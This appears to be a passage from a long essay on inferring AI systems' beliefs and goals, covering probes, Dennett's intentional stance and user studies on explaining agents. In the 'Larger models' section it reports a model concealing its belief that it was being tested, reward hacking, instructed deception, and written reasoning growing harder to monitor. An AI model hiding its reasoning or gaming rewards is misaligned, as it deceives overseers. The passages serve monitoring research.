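The 45.2% figure could mean that the model often doesn't act on what it believes and values, and there is some evidence for this. In three decisions where the model walked into a wall, it correctly answered in a separate query that the way was blocked. It also answered six questions about its situation at each stage of its reasoning. In 66 of the 161 cases where its preferred move changed from a best move to a worse one, it still answered all six correctly. But these questions covered only the neighbouring walls, the key and the door, so a model could answer them all correctly and still go the wrong way because it had misjudged which route was shorter.

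The activations also contained information that the model's moves did not reflect. In a separate experiment in a grid with four rooms, Okcu and colleagues fitted values to the moves of a planning program that always takes a shortest route, which raised the accuracy of the predictions from 45.4% to 96.0%. The activations must therefore distinguish the states well enough to rank the moves correctly. However, a planner's moves are easier to predict than a language model's because they are more regular. The result also doesn't show that the model wants to make the planner's moves.

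A simpler explanation is that the estimates of belief and value are poor. The model is given the whole grid, including its own position, so it would be odd if reasoning made it less certain of that position. The probes read only three tokens before the answer, while the model can look back at the map. When asked about neighbouring walls in 15 states, the model was always right, whereas the probes were right between 73% and 100% of the time, depending on the direction. The loss of sharpness may just mean that those three tokens no longer hold much information about the map.

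The inferred values look even less reliable. In Arghal and colleagues' grids with a key and a door, the model made a best move 98.7% of the time. An observer who assumed that its objective was to fetch the key, open the door and reach the goal would have predicted nearly all of these moves without looking inside the model, except where several moves tied for best. Okcu and colleagues used a different grid, where the model favoured a best move 76.7% of the time even partway through its reasoning. Values that predict fewer than half of its moves are unlikely to describe its goal well.

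This also makes the belief-action gap harder to interpret. The researchers fitted one set of values to the moves made before reasoning and another to those made afterwards, so some of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may come from a change in the values rather than in how the model uses its beliefs. They acknowledge that their method recovers inferred preferences, which may differ from the model's actual values, and that a probe shows only what can be decoded.

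### A log of beliefs and goals

Chalmers argues that we need better methods for finding *propositional attitudes*, such as believing or wanting something to be the case. Knowing which concepts are active in a model is not enough, because a model with "kill" and "humans" both active could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even knowing the whole proposition may not be enough, because a model that believes a war has started is very different from one that wants to start a war.

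Chalmers proposes, as a long-term aim, *thought logging*, a system that lists a model's main beliefs and goals as the model runs. For a chess program, the log might show the goal of winning, 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, and the goal of making that move. This revives David Lewis's 1974 project of working out everything a man called Karl believes and desires from the physical facts about him.

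Goals are difficult to identify with current methods, as Chalmers recognises. To train a probe, researchers need examples for which they already know the right answer. They know where the tiles are on an Othello board, but they have no independent list of a model's goals. The belief-action study had to infer values from the model's choices, using activations only to describe the states. It therefore has the same ambiguity as inverse reinforcement learning, in which many rewards can explain the same behaviour.

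Chalmers also accepts that an account of a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than an account of its beliefs and goals. Like Dennett, he values accounts of beliefs and goals for the general patterns they reveal. He also values them because people can understand them and because they give reasons for actions.

Friedman and Duede reply that internal evidence can't identify a belief or desire unless we also know how the system behaves across many situations. One of their examples is the difference between believing a claim and *accepting* it, which means treating it as true for practical purposes. An engineer who believes a bridge can carry ten tonnes may plan as if it could carry only five. Both beliefs and acceptances guide action, so we can't tell whether a model believes a claim or accepts it just by finding that the model represents it as true. We can find out by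 changing the evidence and the stakes, because beliefs should follow the evidence, while acceptances also depend on what is at risk.

Friedman and Duede make a similar point about intentions. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, its activations can represent possible final words in advance. A rejected word, such as "cat", may still influence a line that ends in "hat". The philosopher Williams takes this as evidence that the model is not committed to its choice in the way a person with an intention would be. They answer that people often keep a plan B in mind while carrying out plan A. Watching what the model does when its first plan fails would help settle the disagreement.

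The two positions are closer than they seem. Chalmers thinks that what a state represents depends partly on how the system uses it, and Friedman and Duede still see value in looking inside models. A probe also needs behavioural tests across many situations before it can be useful for prediction. If a probe indicates that a model wants to finish its task, an observer can rely on that reading only after checking what the model does when the probe gives it, including when finishing the task would cause harm.

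### Larger models

Researchers have begun to read beliefs from much larger models without deciding in advance what to look for. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another copy to reconstruct it from the description. In Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The training rewarded accurate reconstruction but did not directly reward true descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods.

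Another of Anthropic's methods, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts represented in a model's intermediate layers. According to the roundup *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, it revealed a small set of active concepts on which multi-step reasoning causally depends. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present early results in *Circuits Updates* from an improved version that more reliably finds the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning. These steps would help an observer work out what a model believes, but they do not by themselves show what it is trying to achieve.

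Sometimes it may be enough to detect a kind of behaviour without identifying the goal behind it. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how people score its work. Goodfire built probes to detect this signal as the model runs. But even a probe that reliably detects a behaviour may not reveal what causes it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes this distinction in a study of probes for instructed deception, and also examines a probe for cheating on coding tests.

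Evidence from inside models is becoming more important because models' written reasoning may reveal less. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Partly for these reasons, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could improve safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Anthropic already monitors its models with tools that translate activations into text, but its interpretability team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

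## Explaining agents by their objectives

A monitor that predicts an AI system's bad behaviour is useful even if nobody knows why the system behaves badly. But people also want explanations, and they usually look for a purpose. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) cites an estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations of behaviour refer to intentions. An objective adds nothing to a forecast based on the full policy, so if the objective explains anything, it must explain something other than which action comes next.

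### 198 bits or 7

An objective can make a policy much shorter to describe. Suppose a robot on an open 10-by-10 grid always takes a shortest route to a charger in one of the cells. We can write out its policy by listing one of four moves for each of the other 99 cells, which takes 198 bits at 2 bits per move. If the reader already knows how the robot plans routes and breaks ties, we only have to name the charger's cell, which takes about 7 bits because there are 100 cells.

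The description is this short partly because the reader knows the tie rule. Wherever the charger is, 81 cells lie outside its row and column, and the robot has two equally good moves in each of them. A reader who knew the planner but not the tie rule would need another 81 bits to reconstruct the policy, for a total of 88.

If the reader doesn't know the planner, we have to describe it too. Suppose the planner and tie rule take 1,000 bits. For a single robot, listing the moves would then be shorter. But for six robots with different chargers, the lists take 1,188 bits, while the planner, tie rule and six goals take 1,042. We seldom notice this extra length when we explain one another's actions, because we already have a rough idea of how people plan.

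Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, uses this kind of saving to define when a pattern is real. One example is a picture of 900 black or white dots, which takes 900 bits to transmit dot by dot. If the dots form five black bars with a few stray dots, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer bits. Dennett holds that a pattern exists in the data if some description is shorter than the dot-by-dot one, whether or not anyone finds that description. Giving the picture a short name, such as "F", doesn't count, because the name has to belong to a system that could name every possible picture, and some names in such a system would need all 900 bits.

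By this standard, a goal can be a real pattern in a robot's behaviour even if the robot makes mistakes. Each exception to the planner's route takes about 9 bits to describe, 7 for the cell and 2 for the move. With another 7 bits for the number of exceptions, a robot that goes wrong in five cells takes 59 bits to describe. With 21 exceptions, this method takes more bits than the full list.

More than one pattern in the same behavior can be real. Dennett imagines two observers who bet on what a woman called Ella will do, each using a different account of her beliefs and desires. Both make money overall, but they sometimes disagree, even about whether she will kill herself. If neither can improve their account by studying its failures, Dennett thinks there may be no deeper fact about which one describes her real beliefs. Compression can therefore show that an objective captures something about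 a system without showing that it does so better than every rival.

### The Martians and the stockbroker

In *True Believers*, Dennett imagines Martians who know so much physics that they can predict every human movement without attributing beliefs or desires to anyone. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict how the broker's fingers will dial the phone and vocal cords will vibrate. Dennett argues that they still miss something if they don't see that countless other movements, including those of other brokers, would have had the same effect on the market.

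One of the Martians then enters a predicting contest with a human. They hear Mrs Gardner on the phone with someone who will be home within the hour, bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks this person to pick up some wine. The human predicts that a car will arrive within an hour and two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating many other things, such as the car braking at a junction five miles away and so avoiding a crash. The human's success would look like magic to a Martian with no idea of what people want.

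*Real Patterns* uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off, to make the comparison more exact. A single rule determines each cell's next state from its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are on. Nothing is random or hidden, so anyone with enough time can calculate the future perfectly. In principle, someone could build a chess-playing computer out of these cells. An observer could predict its next move by calculating the states of a few trillion cells over a few hundred thousand steps, or by looking for the best move. The second method can fail if the program plays badly or stray cells damage the machine, but it is the only practical one.

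A Martian with unlimited computing power could calculate what the broker will do without attributing an objective to the broker. It could even work out what would have happened if the broker had dialled with a different finger, by running the calculation again. After a billion such calculations, it would have a list of movements that lead to an order for shares, but it still might not know what those movements have in common.

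In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett considers the many ways an animal looks for food, in response to many different sights and smells. He doubts that a chemical account would reveal anything common to these behaviours but absent from the rest of what the animal does. In each case, though, the animal wants food and does what it thinks will provide some.

jacktlab, in *Efficient parrots need "understanding"*, retells a fable of Dennett's in which the common feature is truth. One machine sends strings of bits to another, which flashes a red light for statements it judges true and a green light for those it judges false. Engineers who traced every circuit could predict each flash. But unless they read the strings as statements, they could not explain why these particular strings all produce red.

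### If the charger moved

An objective can also help us work out what would happen if something changed. If we move the charger to another cell, the old list of 99 moves is no use, but we can derive a new one from the goal. If the robot can see the charger, its full policy already includes that new list, because it consists of 100 lists, one for each position the charger could be in. "It goes to the charger" is a summary of those lists, which take 19,800 bits in all.

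The robot may instead have the location of one cell built in, in which case it will keep going to that cell after we move the charger. Before the move, it behaves exactly like a robot that seeks the charger, and both goals take about 7 bits to name, so we can't tell from the compression which goal is right.

Even the robot's complete policy isn't enough to predict what it would do if its designers changed its goal and left everything else alone, because the policy describes only how the robot behaves with its current goal. We can make that prediction if we know that the robot stores its goal separately from its planner, so that a designer could replace one without the other. A trained network may have no such separate part, which makes a claim like "it would have gone left if it had wanted the other charger" much less definite.

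Counterfactuals also separate the effects an agent intends from side effects, as in Ward and colleagues' test for intention. In one of their examples, a robot surgeon operates to save a patient, who dies because of the operation. A record of the operation and its result would not distinguish this surgeon from a murderous one, so we need to know what each would have done in other cases.

### Why training produced this policy

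Suppose the robot turns left whenever its camera shows a certain junction. The image causes the turn, and the robot's training caused it to respond to that image by turning left rather than right. The philosopher Fred Dretske called the first kind of cause a *triggering* cause and the second a *structuring* cause. During training, left turns at that junction led to the charger, which earned a reward, and the reward strengthened the connection between the image and the turn.

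The full policy specifies which image leads to which turn, but not how the connection arose. A reward can therefore explain why a system has its policy, even to someone who could already predict everything the system will do. Dretske thought people's reasons work similarly. Through learning, a brain state comes to control a movement because of what that state indicates about the world.

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett argues that a system shaped by evolution or learning may follow good rules of reasoning without representing those rules anywhere. He compares this to birds' wings, which conform to the principles of aerodynamics because selection favoured wings that worked, even though no bird contains a statement of those principles.

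Explaining an agent's behavior by how it was trained can be accurate and still mislead someone who uses the explanation to make predictions. The CoinRun agent learned to run right because it was rewarded for reaching coins, but once the coin is somewhere else, we can better predict where the agent will go by assuming its goal is to reach the end of the level.

### Are objectives useful fictions?

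Dennett compares beliefs to centres of gravity. The philosopher Peter Smith objected that it is strictly false that the Earth and the Moon attract each other as if each were a single point, though the simplification is useful for many calculations. On this view, a robot's goal might also be a convenient falsehood. Dretske, by contrast, considered centres of gravity perfectly real. Dennett thinks we should ask whether an abstraction is a good one. His invented example of a bad one is "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is as well defined as a centre of gravity but has no use in any science.

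The computer scientist John McCarthy took a similar view in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). He thought concepts such as belief have meaning only within approximate theories, and that we shouldn't reject them just because we can't say how they would apply in every conceivable state of the world.

Dennett attributes roughly to Richard Rorty the more radical criticism that we only think such explanations succeed because we all encourage each other to use them. He replies that the same would then be true of astrology, yet nobody has become rich by betting on astrological patterns, only by selling them. An attributed objective can be tested in the same way, by whether bets based on it would make money. The utilities that Zhou and Ackerman fitted to language models predicted the models' other choices between outcomes very well, but did not predict which essays the models would write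 better.

Some readers of a draft of *Real Patterns* took Dennett to mean that beliefs don't cause anything. Dennett answers with the example of a sign in a restaurant window that reads "Free Lunch". The sign will probably draw a bigger crowd in New York than in Tokyo, and changing what it means to passers-by will affect the crowd more than changing its typeface. Dennett sees no reason to deny that beliefs are causes if we can change how people behave by changing what they believe.

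Goals might still be only a human way of looking at things. McGregor and Chrisley (2020), in *The Physical Mandate for Belief-Goal Psychology*, address this by imagining a scientist who has no concept of a goal and understands only physics. She studies a small blob on a floor beneath two chutes, 10 cm apart, with a line running between them. A ball falls through one of the chutes, and in more than 90% of trials the blob ends up directly under that chute within five seconds. She has never seen the blob's route, but she knows the blob never exceeds a certain speed.

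Suppose this speed is 2 cm per second. If the scientist knows which chute the ball will come out of, she can predict which side of the line the blob will be on after three seconds. The blob will then have two seconds left, so it must be within 4 cm of the chute to reach it in time, and the line is 5 cm from the chute. She has used a later result to predict an earlier movement, much as we do when we say that the blob is trying to get under the ball.

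In a second version, the scientist also knows which parts of the setup can affect the blob. She can then improve her predictions by asking what would put the blob under the ball in an imagined world that may differ from the real one. McGregor and Chrisley argue that this imagined world plays the role of a belief, and the result in that world plays the role of a goal. If they are right, an observer without human habits of explanation would have reason to invent the concepts of belief and goal.

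### Why does the stance keep working?

Jack Koch's blog post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* applies Dennett's view to AI. Koch argues that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent. A system is an agent just if it can be reliably predicted from the intentional stance. Once we understand how a system works well enough to predict it better in another way, we have less need to think of it as an agent.

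In a comment, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah largely accepted this as an account of how people use the word "agent", but argued that it can't support a case for AI risk. A common argument for AI risk is that an advanced system will pursue the wrong goal, and will therefore do something no system has done before that leads to human extinction. If "pursuing a goal" only means that the goal predicts the system's behaviour, we still have to explain why it does, and why the prediction should hold in a situation that involves human extinction when it has only been tested in situations that didn't. Shah thought the explanation would have to come from elsewhere, such as how the system works inside, which solutions training tends to favour, or measured trends.

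Koch answered that we could require a goal-based description to keep working in new situations. To build one that does, we would want it to match the processes that produce the behaviour, which requires further assumptions about the system's design and training. But in Koch's view, "agent" still means a system that such a description works for, and the assumptions explain why it works. Shah agreed.

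So the definition still holds, but it does not justify a forecast about anything new. One of the two robots sees the charger, and the other has a cell's location built in. Until the charger moves, we can predict both perfectly by attributing the same goal to them. To know what each will do afterwards, we have to look inside them, find out how their designers made them, or move the charger and watch.

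### A vacuum cleaner with a low battery

Naming a goal saved so many bits on the grid because the reader already had a planner to work out the actions from the goal. In Dennett's version of the intentional stance, the reader instead predicts actions by assuming that the agent is rational. Datteri (2026) argues in *The Attribution of Rationality to Robots* that people may attribute beliefs and desires to a robot without assuming that it is rational.

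Suppose two people see a robotic vacuum cleaner's battery light come on. Both think that the robot wants to recharge and believes its dock is in the kitchen. One expects it to do whatever is most rational. The other relies on a rule that when the robot wants to recharge, it turns towards the room where it believes its dock is. Both correctly predict that it will turn towards the kitchen. But if someone has shut the nearest door, the first may expect it to go round by the hall, and the second may expect it to bump into the door.

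Datteri suggests that the second person is taking a kind of design stance that Dennett doesn't discuss, one that includes mental states. Conversely, psychologists using rational analysis predict a system's behaviour by working out what would be best given its goal, surroundings and limits, without assuming that it has any beliefs.

The most advanced questionnaire on how people see robots doesn't separate these possibilities. It presents 34 picture stories about a robot called iCub. In one, iCub leans towards an opponent's cards, and participants move a slider between "iCub was trying to cheat by looking at opponent's cards" and "iCub was unbalanced for a moment". Someone who moves the slider towards the first description may attribute a desire to iCub, but we don't know whether they expect it to cheat competently or what they expect it to do if the opponent looks up.

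Datteri points to a 1995 experiment with one-year-olds by György Gergely and colleagues as a possible model for better tests. One group repeatedly saw a ball take a curved path around an obstacle to its destination. When the researchers removed the obstacle, these infants were more surprised by the same curved path than by a straight one they had never seen. They apparently expected the ball to take the shortest available route.

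Dennett's version of the intentional stance assumes by definition that the agent is rational. But Dennett declined to say exactly what rationality is, so two people who adopt the stance may predict different actions for the same agent.

### Learning how a car drives

Whether objectives help people predict agents is partly an empirical question. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017) tested it in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, using a simulated self-driving car whose objective was a weighted sum of features such as distance from other cars, acceleration, turning and distance from its goal. People had to infer the weights from examples of the car's driving, which the researchers chose to make this easier.

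After watching the examples, each participant saw six new traffic situations. In each, they predicted the car's route from four options and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. Their score was the confidence rating, counted as positive if they were right and negative if they were wrong.

Which examples are most informative depends on how people reason. One example was enough for a perfect reasoner, because every other set of weights the researchers considered would have produced at least a slightly different route. Real people may not notice such small differences, so the researchers tried several other assumptions about how people reason. The best was that people reject an objective only if its route would look clearly different from the one they saw. In a study with 191 participants, of whom 161 passed an attention check, examples chosen on this basis led to better scores than the single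 example (p = 0.025, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in 40 if the two methods were equally good).

Further groups showed that it was harder to beat eight examples from random situations.

| How the researchers chose the examples | Result against random examples |
|---|---|
| Assuming people confuse similar routes | Higher, but not reliably (p = 0.23) |
| One random example of each driving strategy | Not reliably different (p = 0.16) |
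| Both methods together | Higher (p = 0.049) |

The last result is only just significant, and Huang and colleagues made several comparisons without correcting for them. A clearer finding was that people did badly when they had seen the car use only one of two opposite strategies. If they had seen it merge in front of another car but never behind one, they tended to think it would always merge in front. Many participants seem to have expected the car to repeat what they had seen, whereas someone who had inferred its objective would have known that the choice depends on the other car's position and speed.

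Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) compared these two ways of learning in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*. They chose some sets of examples to suit a person who infers the agent's reward and then plans as the agent would, and others to suit a person who finds the most similar example and predicts the same action. In simulations, inferring the reward worked better in a 9-by-9 grid, but copying the most similar example worked better for an agent that decided when to give HIV patients each of two drugs.

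They then asked 147 people to predict actions the examples had not covered, in the grid or the disguised HIV task. People used different methods in different contexts, and in some cases did better when the examples suited their method. This makes sense if an objective is useful only to someone who can work out how to achieve it. Most people can see how to cross a grid, but few could choose the better drug for a patient's health without knowing what either drug does.

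An agent can also describe its plan in words. In the user study in *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), people predicted what a warehouse robot would do as it described its plan step by step. In each of 12 scenarios, the robot had to collect two objects and leave by one of three doors, and in half of them it also had to recharge. Participants could see the map but did not know the robot's goal. If there were four objects, there would be 18 possible combinations of two objects and a door. Learning the door would leave 6 of these, while learning one of the objects would leave 9. The most useful thing for an agent to mention first therefore depends on what the listener doesn't yet know.

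### Reward bars

Suppose an agent in a strategy game is choosing between two targets and expects 70 points from one and 50 from the other. It will choose the first, but the totals don't show why it expects more. *Reward decomposition* splits each total by type of reward.

| | Damage to enemies | Damage to friends | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack the fort | +120 | −50 | 70 |
| Attack the tank | +60 | −10 | 50 |

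A user can see from this that the agent prefers the fort even though it expects to harm more friends.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, showed bars of this kind to people with no training in AI. The 124 participants watched an agent make 14 decisions in a simple strategy game. One group saw the reward bars, another saw maps of which parts of the screen most affected the agent's estimates, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither. Before each decision, participants predicted which of four areas the agent would attack. At the end, they described how the agent made decisions.

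People who saw reward bars gave better descriptions than those who didn't (p = 0.012). The bars also revealed a flaw that was hard to see in the agent's behaviour. The agent predicted large penalties for harming its friends, even when attacking enemies. It had learned its estimates while sometimes choosing targets at random, and those estimates still accounted for random attacks after training, when it no longer made them. Only eight participants noticed this, all of whom had seen the bars.

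The reward bars did not reliably improve predictions. In one decision, the agent surprised most people by attacking an enemy elsewhere instead of a tank that threatened a friend. Of the 19 people whom the researchers counted as predicting this correctly, 13 had seen reward bars. In another, everyone who had seen only the bars guessed wrong because they didn't realise how much the agent's own health mattered. In three decisions, the group with both kinds of explanation did worst and the group with neither did best. Some people with both tried to consider everything they had seen, while people with neither used simple rules, such as that the agent attacks the weakest enemy. Across all the decisions, these effects cancelled out.

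Understanding what an agent values may be easier than predicting its next action. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) found that reward decomposition helped people judge which of two rewards an agent preferred, both in Pac-Man and in a driving task. Adding a summary of the agent's behaviour in important situations gave no overall improvement. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) also measured success by asking people about the agent's preferences, in two studies with 115 and 49 participants. People who answer such questions well may still be unable to predict what the agent will do when its preferences conflict.

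Reward bars also require designers to divide the reward into meaningful types before training. The agent in the strategy game had six types, such as damage to enemy forts. Nobody has a comparable list for a language model whose goals are in dispute.

### What the agent expected

An agent's designers may know its reward without knowing what result the agent expected from an action. Yau and colleagues prove that the designers can't always work this out afterwards from the agent's value estimates. Suppose a mouse can enter either of two corridors, each leading to a choice between a cheese worth 2 and a crumb worth 1. The best result is worth 2 in either corridor, so we can't tell from that value which cheese the mouse expects to eat.

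Their solution is to keep a second record during training. Whenever the agent updates its estimate of an action's value, it also updates a map of how often it expects to visit each later state and take each action there, with distant visits counting for less. Then

value of an action = Σ (expected visits × reward), taken over all later states and actions

If the mouse expects to eat the upper cheese once and nothing else, the value is 1 × 2 = 2, and the map shows which cheese the mouse expects to eat. The equation holds exactly for an agent that stores its estimates in a table and starts them all at zero. It is not guaranteed to hold for a deep neural network, though Yau and colleagues found that the maps were still informative.

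In one comparison, two agents played blackjack, in which a player draws cards and loses by going over 21. One was well trained, and the other had learned from a small, fixed set of past games. The second agent's map showed that it overestimated how often another card would take it over 21, which explained why it stopped too early. A simulation of its future games would have shown what was likely to happen, but not this overestimate.
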